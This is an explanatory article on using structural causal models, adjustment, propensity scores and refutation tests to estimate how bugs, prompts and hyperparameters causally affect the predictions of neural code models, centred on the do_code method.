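# Explaining the predictions of neural code models with structural causal models and counterfactual interventions

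## What a code model predicts, and what it means to explain a prediction causally

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code to assign probabilities to pieces of code. Examples include the large language models that programmers use to write and complete programs, and much smaller networks that researchers train for a single study. Explaining a model's predictions causally means picking something that could have been different, such as a bug in the input, the wording of the prompt or the number of layers in the network, and estimating how much the predictions would change if someone changed only that. The tools come from causal inference, a branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, including actions that nobody has yet taken.

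Interest in such explanations grew out of dissatisfaction with accuracy scores. In *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) noted that language researchers increasingly doubted accuracy metrics, which tend to overestimate performance, and argued that such metrics don't explain how a model arrives at its output. They proposed do_code, a method that builds a causal graph around a trained model and uses it to estimate the effects of chosen changes. Scores have risen considerably since then. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, the top entry on one public leaderboard had reached 97.00% by September 2026, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its results in February, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Scores this high leave little room to measure further improvement, and they don't show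 what the predictions depend on.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Code enters a model as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a whole keyword such as `while`, an operator, or a fragment of a longer name, which people call a subword. Palacio and colleagues define a neural code model by the probability it assigns to each token given the tokens before it:

p(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The network condenses the earlier tokens into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and converts that state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software that generates code picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To study the model on existing code, a researcher can instead feed in that code and record, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. This is the next-token probability, and it can be tiny when the model assigns most of the probability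 to a different token. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives an example in which `!=` has a probability of 0.95 and the `==` in the actual code has 0.01.

Some models are trained to predict hidden, or "masked", tokens from the code on both sides. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) used one such model, CodeBERT, to measure how predictable code is. Masked prediction has since returned in diffusion models for code, such as *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026). In the procedure described in *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (2026), generation starts with every position masked. Each pass predicts all the masked positions and keeps some of the predictions, so the model can generate several tokens at once and in any order. Anyone measuring such a model has to state which tokens were visible when it made each prediction, because it doesn't generate them in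 a fixed left-to-right order.

Researchers usually score a stretch of code by its cross-entropy per token, or loss, which is the mean negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. Lower is better. Suppose a loop condition has the three tokens `i`, `<` and `n`, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so the loss is 0.77. Its exponential, about 2.15, is the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. If the programmer mistakenly wrote `<=` instead of `<`, and the model assigned `<=` a probability of 0.1 and `n` still 0.25, the loss would nearly double to 1.46.

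The choice between summing and averaging token losses matters because a sum gives longer code a higher loss even when each token is just as predictable. If a six-token stretch has the same three probabilities twice over, the sum doubles to 4.6 but the mean is still 0.77. The formula that Palacio and colleagues print is a sum over the sequence, while *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) divides by the number of tokens. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) also normalises per token, because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, however good the sequence is. Averaging does not remove every effect of length. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) lists token position, the choice of model and the choice of tokenizer (the program that cuts code into tokens) as factors that distort perplexity,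 and recommends correcting for position.

### Bugs, and the things that go with bugs

Models tend to do worse on buggy code, a pattern known before neural networks took over the field. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined about 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten Java projects and found that buggy code was less predictable to a statistical language model, and became more predictable as programmers fixed it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, saw a similar gap in code completion. They took lines known to have had bugs, gave seven language models the code before each line, and compared the completions with the buggy and fixed versions. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these cases correctly, against 29.85% for ordinary code. Of the bugs that the seven models produced, 44.44% matched the historical bug exactly. These models have since been replaced by newer ones,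 but the comparison is hard to interpret whichever model is used.

This is difficult because buggy code differs from other code in more ways than the bug. Palacio and colleagues open their paper with this case and sketch three graphs that could explain the correlation. In one, the bug lowers accuracy. In another, low accuracy produces the bug. They rule this out because the model's performance cannot put a bug into its input. In the remaining graph, which they consider the most likely, a third variable affects both the bug and accuracy.

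Length is their leading example of a third variable. Longer methods (a method is a function belonging to a class) have more places for a bug and more tokens that add to a summed loss. In a small GPT-2 model that the team trained on Java, the number of subwords in a method had an association of about 0.87 with the method's cross-entropy. Statement type could be another third variable. Guo and colleagues found that `if` statements were the most common construct in their bug-prone code, so part of their gap could come from the kind of statement involved. Exposure could also matter, because a model's training data may have contained the buggy version of a line more often than the repaired one. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) takes exposure into account and removes differences in context by comparing the two versions after identical preceding code, though the versions can still differ in length.

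### Structural causal models

To argue about these possibilities with any precision, researchers write them down as a structural causal model: a directed graph without cycles, plus an equation for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and from factors outside the model. For buggy code, let Z be the length of a method, T the treatment (the variable whose effect is in question, here buggy or fixed), and Y the outcome, here the loss. One possible model is:

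Z = f(U₁)
T = g(Z, U₂)
Y = h(T, Z, U₃)

The U terms stand for all unmodelled factors, such as the programmer's experience or how odd the variable names are. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) completes the definition with a probability distribution over the U terms. Once the U values for one method are set, the equations determine the values of the other variables.

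Length is a confounder in this model, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. A confounder makes the two correlate even if the treatment has no effect. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome. *CodeSCM* (2025), a causal model of code generation, has two mediators, the meaning of the code and the meaning of the natural language. The parts of a prompt affect the correctness of the generated program through these meanings, which are not directly observed.

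The same variable can be a confounder or a mediator. Suppose the typical repair inserts a missing check, which adds a line. Then fixing the bug changes the length, so the arrow runs from T to Z and length is a mediator. Correlations are not enough to tell which it is. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, criticizes the common practice of treating any variable that correlates with both treatment and outcome as a potential confounder, because every variable on the causal path between them also correlates with both. An analyst has to judge what causes what before any statistical correction makes sense.

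It remains to say what an effect is. A potential outcome is the value that the outcome would take for one unit under one given value of the treatment. For a method u there are two, Y(buggy, u) and Y(fixed, u), and the bug's effect on that method is the difference. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of this difference over a population of methods:

ATE = E[Y(buggy) − Y(fixed)]

The average treatment effect (ATE) is measured in the units of the outcome, so an ATE of 0.3 means that bugs raise the model's loss by 0.3 on average. In medicine, a patient either takes the drug or does not, so we never observe the other potential outcome. Code is easier to study because, if we have versions of a method with and without the bug, we can run the same model on both. If we have only one version, we have to estimate the missing outcome from comparable methods.

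### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. An association question is about the data as they are, such as how much higher the loss is on the buggy methods in this dataset than on the fixed ones. It concerns p(y | t), the distribution of the outcome among cases where the treatment happened to equal t. An intervention question is about an action, such as what the average loss would be if someone fixed every method in the dataset. It concerns p(y | do(t)), where do(t) means setting the treatment to t from outside. A counterfactual question is about a particular case. For example, if a method contained `<=` and had a loss of 2.0, what would its loss have been if the programmer had written `<`? *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*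 (2026) notes that intervention questions are typically about the future, while counterfactual questions are about events that have already occurred.

The answers can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant people also show a symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe a drug to people with that symptom. Among people who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of the others, a gap of 42 percentage points (the chapter prints 0.43, but its figures of 0.7414 and 0.3197 give 0.42). Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looked good because it went mostly to people who were likely to survive anyway. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the people who went untreated and died would have survived with the drug, a figure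 that neither comparison contains.

All of those numbers follow from equations written for the chapter. Researchers who have only data lack such equations, and the chapter proves that data from one level almost always leave questions at the levels above undetermined. Answering those questions requires additional information, which in practice comes from the graph.

Palacio and colleagues call their treatments "counterfactual interventions", but they place their analysis mainly at the levels of association and intervention. They estimate averages over many snippets of code, not what would have happened to a particular snippet under a different treatment.

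### The adjustment formula

Conditioning on a variable is different from intervening on it. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain that conditioning narrows attention to certain cases without changing anything in the world, whereas intervening fixes the variable, so its usual causes no longer affect it. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the treatment, which here means the arrow from length to bugginess. In *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026) call it confounding when p(y | t) and p(y | do(t)) differ.

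The deletion also shows how to compute the effect of an intervention without carrying one out. Write p* for probabilities in the altered graph. By definition p(y | do(t)) equals p*(y | t), and the law of total probability splits this by length:

p(y | do(t)) = Σ p\*(y | t, z) p\*(z | t), summed over all values z

With its incoming arrow gone, the treatment no longer depends on length, so p\*(z | t) is simply p\*(z). The deletion leaves two other things untouched. The mix of lengths in the population is what it was, so p\*(z) = p(z). The way the loss responds to bugs and length is also what it was, so p\*(y | t, z) = p(y | t, z). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

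p(y | do(t)) = Σ p(y | t, z) p(z)

Ordinary conditioning has almost the same form:

p(y | t) = Σ p(y | t, z) p(z | t)

Conditioning and adjustment differ only in how they weight each length. Conditioning uses how common the length is among methods with that treatment, while adjustment uses how common it is overall. For an average loss, the same formulas hold with the mean outcome in place of p(y | t, z).

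In a hypothetical set of 100 buggy and 100 fixed methods, 80 of the buggy methods and 20 of the fixed ones are long. The model's loss is 1.0 on short methods and 2.0 on long ones, whether or not they are buggy.

| | Short | Long | Raw mean loss | Adjusted mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 20 | 80 | 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.5 |
| Fixed | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.5 |

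Adjusting for method length reduces the apparent penalty for bugs from the raw gap of 0.6 to zero. Of the 200 methods, 100 are long, so long and short methods each get a weight of one half. With those weights, both groups average 1.5. Palacio and colleagues report the same pattern in real data, where bugs have a large raw association with loss but an adjusted effect close to zero.

Adjusting for length can still show an effect of the bug itself. If a bug in the example added 0.3 to the loss at either length, the buggy methods would have a raw mean of 2.1 and the raw gap would grow to 0.9. The adjusted means would be 1.8 and 1.5, which differ by the 0.3 that the bug adds.

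But the calculation assumes that length comes before the bug. Suppose that, with the same original numbers, the bugs instead made the methods long, perhaps because programmers had pasted in redundant code. Then no arrow enters the treatment, so p(y | do(t)) equals p(y | t). The bug's effect is the full 0.6, all of it through length, and adjusting for length would wrongly give zero.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point with a drug trial. When the third variable is the patient's gender, which influences who takes the drug, they adjust for it. The adjusted recovery rates are 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, although the unadjusted totals make the drug look harmful. When the third variable is blood pressure measured at the end of the study, which the drug affects, they do not adjust for it.

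Choosing between the two readings of the 200 methods requires knowing how those methods came to be long. More data would not help because, as Pearl observes, a result stays sensitive to its causal assumptions however large the sample is.

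## Setting up the causal graph for a code model

In do_code, Palacio and colleagues first draw a causal graph of the treatment, the outcome and anything that might affect both. Second, they identify the quantity to estimate by checking whether the graph lets them calculate the effect from the data they have, and by which formula. Third, they estimate it from a set of code snippets. Fourth, they change the data or the graph and check that the estimate responds as it should. DoWhy, a free Python library for causal inference, does most of the computation, so the researcher's judgement is needed mainly for drawing the graph.

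### Treatments, outcomes and confounders

A treatment in do_code is either a data intervention, which changes the code that a trained model receives, or a hyperparameter intervention, which changes a setting of the network. The team tried seven treatments.

| Treatment | What differs | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Program repair | Buggy or fixed version of a method | 64,722 Java methods |
| Comments | With or without inline comments | 6,664 Java methods |
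| Type II clones | Edit distance between two nearly identical methods | 666 Java methods |
| Type III clones | Edit distance between two less similar methods | 8,097 Java methods |
| Layers | 1, 2 or 3 in a recurrent network; 6, 12 or 24 in GPT-2 | Java methods from the CodeSearchNet dataset |
| Units | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 per layer in a recurrent network | Java methods from CodeSearchNet |
| Masking | Hidden tokens of one syntactic kind, or as many random ones | 8,299 Python methods |

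Clones are pairs of methods that do the same job. Type II clones differ only in surface features such as names, literal values, types and layout. The clone dataset labels the two members of each pair arbitrarily, so neither is a natural control. Palacio and colleagues therefore used the edit distance between the two as a continuous treatment. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For program repair, they assigned 0 to buggy code and 1 to fixed code. This reverses the sign of the ATE formula given earlier, so a positive estimate means a higher loss on fixed code.

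The researchers use three kinds of outcome, which are the cross-entropy of a whole method, the probability of the correct next token averaged over groups of tokens, and the similarity of two syntax trees. A parser builds a syntax tree to show how the parts of a program fit together, with a node for each `if` statement, comparison, name and so on. To compare two trees, the researchers list the types of node in the original code and in the code the model predicted. If the original has an `if` statement, a comparison, a name and a `return`, and the prediction has a function call instead of the comparison, the lists share three of five distinct types. Their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which doubles the overlap and divides by the sum of the two list sizes, is 6/8, or 0.75. A third similarity measure is based on edit distance.

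Palacio and colleagues initially propose sixteen software metrics as confounders, including lines of code, McCabe complexity (roughly the number of independent routes through a method, so each `if` or loop adds one), the deepest level of nesting and the number of unique words. Most of the rest are counts of returns, loops, comparisons, try/catch statements, parenthesised expressions, string literals, variables and similar constructs. In the program repair case, they also treat the number of subwords, which is not among the sixteen, as a confounder. They extend their reasoning about length to the other metrics and assume that the confounders in every graph are metrics of this kind. They invite other researchers to extend the list.

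### Grouping tokens into syntax categories

A single loss for a method doesn't show which parts of the code became harder to predict. Palacio and colleagues therefore assign tokens to syntax categories and average the next-token probabilities within each. For Java they use ten categories based on keywords and symbols: blocks (brackets, semicolons and the like), exceptions, object-oriented keywords, tests, declarations, conditionals, loops, operators, data types and a category for the rest. For Python they use the node types from the syntax tree, and the parser they used has 196 of these. Their checklist for other researchers places this grouping step before the construction of the graph, because the grouping determines what the outcomes will be.

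The tokenizer complicates the grouping. The method used here, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches 10,000 entries. Because the merges depend on frequency and not grammar, some tokens contained several keywords, and others contained only part of one.

Suppose the tokenizer cuts `while` into `wh` and `ile`, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99. Their average is 0.595, but the probability of the whole keyword is 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.2. The second piece is easy to predict once the first is known, so including it in the average makes the loop category look well predicted. Now suppose that `if(` is one token with a probability of 0.6. It contains both a conditional and a bracket, and there is no way to divide the 0.6 between them. Palacio and colleagues assign each token to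 only one category for Java, so a bracket that has merged with `if` may be left out of the blocks average. They allow categories to overlap for Python, so one prediction can affect two averages, and agreement between those averages is weaker evidence than it looks. Overlap is also common in syntax trees. For example, the `<` in a loop condition lies inside both a comparison and a `while` statement.

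The team trained most of its models itself, partly to control the tokenizer and tie particular tokens to particular categories. Anyone studying a ready-made model has to work with its tokenizer.

Category averages can also be very low, in which case an ATE near zero could still be a large relative change. On the buggy-code dataset, the median normalised probability in the six-layer GPT-2 was 0.09 for blocks and 0.01 for tests. A treatment that completely destroyed this model's ability to predict test keywords would lower a typical method's score by only about 0.01.

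### Back-door paths and instruments

Identifying a causal effect means tracing paths on the graph. Paths that follow the arrows from the treatment to the outcome carry its effect. Back-door paths, which start with an arrow into the treatment, carry the confounding, as in bugginess ← length → loss. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) restates the back-door criterion, which says that adjusting for a set of variables gives the effect if the set blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. Adjustment works only if the analyst has measured enough variables to block all the back-door paths.

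Conditioning on a common cause blocks a path, but conditioning on a common effect, or collider, opens one. Suppose a researcher studies only methods flagged by a tool that reacts to both bugs and unusual code. Flagged methods without bugs must be unusual, and unusual code has a high loss, so bugs would seem to lower the loss among flagged methods. Selecting the dataset this way creates the bias even without a regression. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues warn of selection in software research more generally, because studies that draw on GitHub tend to cover unusually successful or well-maintained projects.

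If an important confounder is unmeasured, an instrumental variable may help. An instrument influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Suppose a company switches on a bug checker for a random half of its teams. The checker lowers the share of buggy methods by 10 percentage points, and a code model's mean loss is 0.03 lower on those teams' code. If the checker affects the loss only by preventing bugs, and a bug raises the loss by the same amount in every method, that amount is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3. We don't need to measure the programmers' skill, because the company chose the teams at random. But if the checker also reformats code, it affects the loss directly and the calculation fails.

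Palacio and colleagues use the number of subwords as an instrument in the clone cases. In the program repair case they treat it as a confounder with an arrow into the loss, but an instrument cannot have an arrow into the outcome. The clone cases use a different outcome, the difference between two losses, but longer methods can also produce larger differences in a summed loss. They reported that graphs with instruments did not do well in testing. do_code also supports the front-door criterion, which relies on a measured mediator that carries the whole effect, but none of the case studies uses it.

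### Who or what assigned the treatment

Whether there is a back-door path to block depends on what makes the treatment vary. When researchers sort existing code into methods with known bugs and methods without, properties of the code, such as its length, can influence which group a method belongs to. The arrow from length to bugginess represents this influence.

When the researcher assigns the treatment, the arrow from a confounder, such as code length, to the treatment can disappear. Suppose the researcher takes 1,000 methods, inserts the same kind of error into each, and runs the model on both versions. The two groups have the same original lengths because they are the same methods, so p(z | t) equals p(z) in the adjustment formula, and conditioning and adjustment give the same answer. The raw difference in mean loss is then the effect of the edit. This requires comparing each edited method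 with its own original. An edit that turns `for` loops into `while` loops applies only to code with loops, so comparing the edited methods with all unedited ones would bring the arrow back.

The same reasoning applies to hyperparameters. When a researcher runs a six-layer and a twelve-layer model on the same methods, the metrics of those methods, such as lines of code, do not influence the researcher's choice of layer counts. The two models may still differ in how they were trained, but adjusting for lines of code cannot correct for that.

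Prompts are a less obvious case. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, who extended do_code to software research in general, gave GPT-3 about 2,900 snippets in three prompt templates, for about 8,770 data points. In their graph, snippet metrics such as length and number of identifiers are common causes of the template and the quality of the generated code. The metrics do affect the wording of the prompt, which contains parts of the snippet, but they can't have affected which template a snippet received, because every snippet received all three. They therefore cannot confound the comparison between templates, although the paper treats them as confounders.

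Two more variables in that study seem to be in the wrong place on the graph. One version of the graph uses the number of words in the prompt as an instrument. The mean, minimum and maximum word counts are each exactly 14 higher under the second template than under the control template (the means are 52.90 and 38.90). The template determines the word count, so the arrow should run from the template to the word count, not the reverse. Another version treats the length of the generated code as an effect modifier, a variable on which the size of the effect depends. The generated code averaged about 85 words under the control template and 113 and 60 under the other two, so the template seems to affect its length too.

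Adjusting for snippet metrics in such an experiment can still make the estimate more precise. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome can do this without introducing bias. For example, if long snippets are harder to complete under every template, adjusting for length removes noise.

The program repair dataset falls between found code and an experiment. Programmers made the repairs, but Palacio and colleagues describe the data as parallel sets of buggy code and its fixed counterpart. If every method appears in both versions, whatever led programmers to repair these methods rather than others applies equally to both groups, so it limits which code the result applies to but doesn't bias the comparison. Any difference in length between the groups then comes from the repairs.

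### Controlling for consequences of the treatment

Adjusting for a mediator can reverse the sign of an effect as well as hide it. Suppose a repair inserts a missing five-token check. Each token adds 0.7 to the summed loss, but the repair also makes the rest of the method easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 1.0. The total effect of the repair is 5 × 0.7 − 1.0 = 2.5. An analyst who compares fixed and buggy methods of the same length removes the 3.5 that came through length and gets −1.0, which has the wrong sign for the repair's total effect on the loss.

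A value of −1.0 would be correct for the direct effect, which is the effect of the repair with length held constant. *CodeSCM* aims to measure direct effects of parts of a prompt. But estimating a direct effect also requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator, here length, and the outcome. A repaired method of 20 lines had fewer than 20 before the repair, so matching it with an unrepaired method of 20 lines compares methods that originally had different lengths. If programmers who write longer methods also choose more unusual names, that difference biases the estimate.

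Many of the proposed confounders in do_code are open to this objection. Inserting a missing check can add a line, a comparison, a `return` statement and a point of McCabe complexity. Palacio and colleagues compare the subword counts of the buggy and fixed groups, so they measured the count on each version, after the treatment. They regard such metrics as common causes, but for paired versions of the same method, the metrics are more naturally regarded as consequences of the treatment.

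Leaving the mediator out of the regression does not avoid the problem if a closely related variable stays in. Cinelli and colleagues give the formula for the linear case. Suppose all variables have unit variance and the repair affects the loss entirely through the number of tokens. Suppose also that the repair has an effect of 0.5 on the number of tokens, which in turn has an effect of 0.9 on lines of code. Adjusting for lines of code alone then leaves (1 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.25 × 0.81), or about 24%, of the repair's effect on the loss.

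Adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is also unsafe. If a variable affects only the treatment, and a hidden confounder remains, adjusting for that variable makes the bias worse. In the linear case, the bias grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − λ²), where λ is the variable's effect on the treatment. With λ = 0.8, it is almost three times as large. The bug checker from the earlier example is such a variable, so adjusting for it would increase the bias, although it is useful as an instrument.

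### Propensity scores and regression

The chosen confounders have far too many combinations of values for analysts to compare buggy and fixed methods within each one. Splitting each of the sixteen metrics into just high and low gives 65,536 combinations, more than the 64,722 methods in the program repair dataset.

The propensity score reduces all the confounders to one number, the probability that a unit receives the treatment given its confounder values. Treated and untreated units with the same score have the same mix of confounder values on average. In the earlier example of 200 methods, 80 of the 100 long methods and 20 of the 100 short ones were buggy, so each long method has a score of 0.8 and each short one has a score of 0.2. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues describe three ways of using these scores.

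Matching pairs each buggy method with a fixed one that has a similar score, and it works if close matches exist. The 80 long buggy methods have only 20 long fixed ones to match, so each long fixed method must be used four times. These pairs give the effect among buggy methods. The ATE also requires a match for every fixed method.

Stratification divides the methods into bands by score, takes the difference within each band, and averages the differences, weighted by band size. Here, the two bands of 100 methods both show no difference, so the effect is zero. If the bands are too wide, some confounding remains within them.

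Weighting counts each method in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment it received. Palacio and colleagues derive this by multiplying and dividing the adjustment formula by p(t | z):

p(y | do(t)) = Σ p(y | t, z) p(z) = Σ p(t, y, z) / p(t | z)

A long buggy method gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a short one gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the 80 long methods count as 100, and so do the 20 short ones. With losses of 2.0 for long methods and 1.0 for short ones, the weighted mean is 1.5. The weighted mean for the fixed methods is also 1.5. Weighting works if the scores are accurate and none is close to 0 or 1, since a buggy method with a score of 0.01 would count as 100 methods.

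Palacio and colleagues use matching for treatments with two values, and linear regression for layers, units and edit distances. Linear regression fits an equation such as Y = a + bT + cZ, where Y is the outcome, T the treatment and Z the confounders, and b estimates the treatment's effect. Cinelli and colleagues note that b equals the average effect if the outcome depends linearly on the treatment and confounders, and that otherwise it may summarise the effect incompletely. Suppose that going from 6 to 12 layers lowers the loss by 0.6 and going from 12 to 24 changes nothing. A straight line fitted to the three points has a slope of about −0.03 per layer, which understates the average effect of the first six added layers (−0.1 each) and overstates that of the next twelve (zero).

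### Ignorability, overlap and treatment versions

All of these estimators, apart from instruments, rest on the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding. The technical name is ignorability, and the standard condition, in the notation used here, is:

{Y(buggy), Y(fixed)} independent of T, given Z

Among methods with the same metrics, such as length, whether a method is buggy must be unrelated to the loss it would have in its buggy and fixed versions. We can then use the loss on fixed methods to estimate the loss that buggy methods with the same metrics would have if they were fixed. This assumption can fail if inexperienced programmers write more bugs and also choose stranger names, because buggy and fixed methods with identical metrics would still differ systematically.

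The paper by Palacio and colleagues prints a different condition, that Y is independent of Z given T. The sentence beside it describes the standard condition, so this is probably a slip in the notation, but the two are not interchangeable. If Y were independent of Z given T, then p(y | t, z) would equal p(y | t), and the adjustment formula would reduce to:

Σ p(y | t, z) p(z) = p(y | t) Σ p(z) = p(y | t)

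Adjustment would never change a raw association. The condition also fails in the team's data, where subwords and loss are strongly associated among both buggy methods (0.87) and fixed ones (0.86). Among the 200 methods, the standard condition holds even though the printed one fails. Long methods have a higher loss in both groups, so Y depends on Z given T, but adjusting for length still gives the correct answer of zero.

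The printed condition can also hold when the comparison is confounded. Suppose Z is the weekday on which a programmer saved the code, and it is unrelated to bugs or loss. The condition then holds even if programmer experience badly confounds the comparison. A researcher who checked this condition would be wrongly reassured that adjusting for Z is enough. The standard condition can't be checked directly, because it concerns outcomes under treatments that the units did not receive.

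A second assumption is overlap, which requires both treatments to have some chance of occurring at every combination of confounder values. If every method with more than six levels of nesting is buggy, there are no fixed methods to compare them with, and a regression will extrapolate from methods with less nesting. Adding confounders makes ignorability more plausible but overlap less so. Zhang and Cai (2025) showed this in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, using a simulation in which one hidden variable drove the treatment and overlap was good. When they replaced that variable with many sparse features resembling words, the estimated propensity scores moved towards 0 and 1, and the problem grew with the number of features. In source code, the full text of a method determines whether it contains the bug, so adjusting for the full text would leave no overlap. Adjusting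 for metrics avoids this by discarding most of the text, but it also discards any confounders in that text.

The estimators also require the treatment to be one well-defined thing, so that the observed loss of a buggy method is its potential outcome under "buggy". Zhang and Cai call this consistency. But a method can be buggy in many ways, such as having a wrong operator, a missing check or a call to the wrong function. An ATE for bugs averages over the mix of bugs in the dataset. If half the bugs are wrong operators that raise the loss by 0.4, and half are missing checks that lower it by 0.4, the average is zero although every bug has an effect. A dataset with a different mix would give a different ATE. Edit distance has the same weakness as a treatment, since ten edits might rename a variable or restructure a loop.

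### The case for drawing the graph

Palacio and colleagues argue for explicit graphs on the ground that probabilities have no direction. The joint distribution of bugs and accuracy can be written in two ways:

p(bug, accuracy) = p(bug) p(accuracy | bug) = p(accuracy) p(bug | accuracy)

Both directions fit any dataset equally well. A graph shows which direction the analyst chose, so someone who disagrees can point to a particular arrow. The objections above to using prompt length and subword counts as instruments are possible only because both teams published graphs that show them in that role, an assumption that a table of regression results would have hidden.

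Learning the graph from data has so far not been a reliable way to settle such disputes. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) applied a standard graph-learning algorithm to defect data from two releases of Ant, a build tool for Java. The graph for version 1.7 shows lines of code causing bugs, but the graph for version 1.5 shows bugs causing lines of code, by way of the number of methods that a class can call. When the team ran randomly chosen pairs of algorithms on the same data, the two graphs typically shared only a quarter of their combined edges. They caution that this test may overstate the problem, and graphs from consecutive releases agreed much better.

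Graphs drawn by people can also be disputed. Hulse and colleagues recall that reviewers rejected one of their papers because they did not trust its reference graphs, which doctoral students had drawn. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues combine the two approaches by having an algorithm propose graphs and experts remove arrows that contradict the order of events. They warn that one reversed or missing arrow can change which variables need adjustment. Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend heavily on the graph, and that their confounders may not suit functional programming languages.

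Hulse and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds across the graphs that the data might support. A researcher who can't defend one direction for the arrow between length and bugs should therefore calculate the effect with each direction and report both results.

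## Testing whether a causal estimate can be trusted

Researchers can test a predictive model by counting its errors on held-out data. They cannot check a causal estimate this way, because the held-out data show only what happened, not what would have happened under the other treatment. *DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021), which describes the library that do_code uses, states that causal assumptions "cannot be fully verified". The library's tests check a few conditions that any sound analysis has to meet. Failing one is a reason to reject the analysis, but an estimate can pass them all and still be wrong.

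### The four refutation tests

Palacio and colleagues use four of the tests that *DoWhy* (Sharma and Kiciman, 2020) lists with their expected results. The earlier example of 200 methods can illustrate what each test detects. The raw gap in loss there, 0.6, comes entirely from length, so the true effect of bugs is zero. An analyst who never measured length could report that bugs raise the loss by 0.6.

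| Test | What the analyst changes | Expected estimate | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random common cause | Adds an independent random variable to the confounders | Same as before | About 0.6 |
| Placebo treatment | Replaces the treatment with random values | About zero | About zero |
| Random subset | Discards a random part of the data | Same as before | About 0.6 |
| Simulated unobserved common cause | Alters treatment and outcome as if a hidden variable affected both | Not drastically different | Depends on the strength chosen |

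The wrong estimate passes the first three tests.

For the random common cause, let the analyst toss a coin for each method and adjust for the result. About half of every kind of method gets heads, so the heads group contains roughly 40 long and 10 short buggy methods, and 10 long and 40 short fixed ones. Their mean losses are 1.8 and 1.2, the same as in the full data, and so are those in the tails group. Averaging the two gaps gives 0.6 again. The adjustment formula shows that this always happens. If R is the random variable and Z the measured confounders, R is independent of everything else, so:

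Σ p(y | t, z, r) p(z, r) = Σ p(y | t, z) p(z)

The right-hand side is the analyst's original formula, whether or not Z includes everything it should. In a finite sample, R will correlate slightly with the other variables by chance, so the estimate changes a little.

If adding an irrelevant variable changes the estimate a lot, the estimator is unstable. Matching is prone to this because the extra variable slightly changes the propensity scores, which can pair each method with a different partner. In the prompt study by Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, one matching estimate went from 0.004 to 0.009 in this test. They describe the test as a way to assess sensitivity to unobserved confounding, but the added variable cannot stand in for a confounder because it affects neither the treatment nor the outcome.

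The placebo test, by contrast, misses the error because shuffling the labels "buggy" and "fixed" breaks the link between bugs and length as well as the link between bugs and loss, which removes the confounding. Each shuffled group has about 50 long and 50 short methods, so both groups average 1.5 and the difference is about zero.

A placebo test can still catch serious mistakes. For example, if a script sorts methods by the folder they came from and ignores the treatment column, the estimate will stay at 0.6 however often the analyst shuffles that column. Sharma and colleagues compare the placebo test to a software integration test, which exercises a whole system at once, and note that a failure does not show which part is at fault. The test is less informative if the original estimate is close to zero, since the placebo estimate will be close to zero too.

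The random subset test checks only the estimation step. If dropping a tenth of the methods changes the estimate substantially, the dataset is too small or a few extreme methods dominate it. The test cannot detect a bias present throughout the data, because every random subset will have the same bias.

Near-zero placebo results don't show that a causal estimate is valid, although Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues interpret them that way. In their own results, the estimated effect for the same two prompt templates is 0.009 with one causal graph and 0.14, about fifteen times as large, with another. Both estimates pass the placebo and random common cause tests, but at most one of them can be the average effect.

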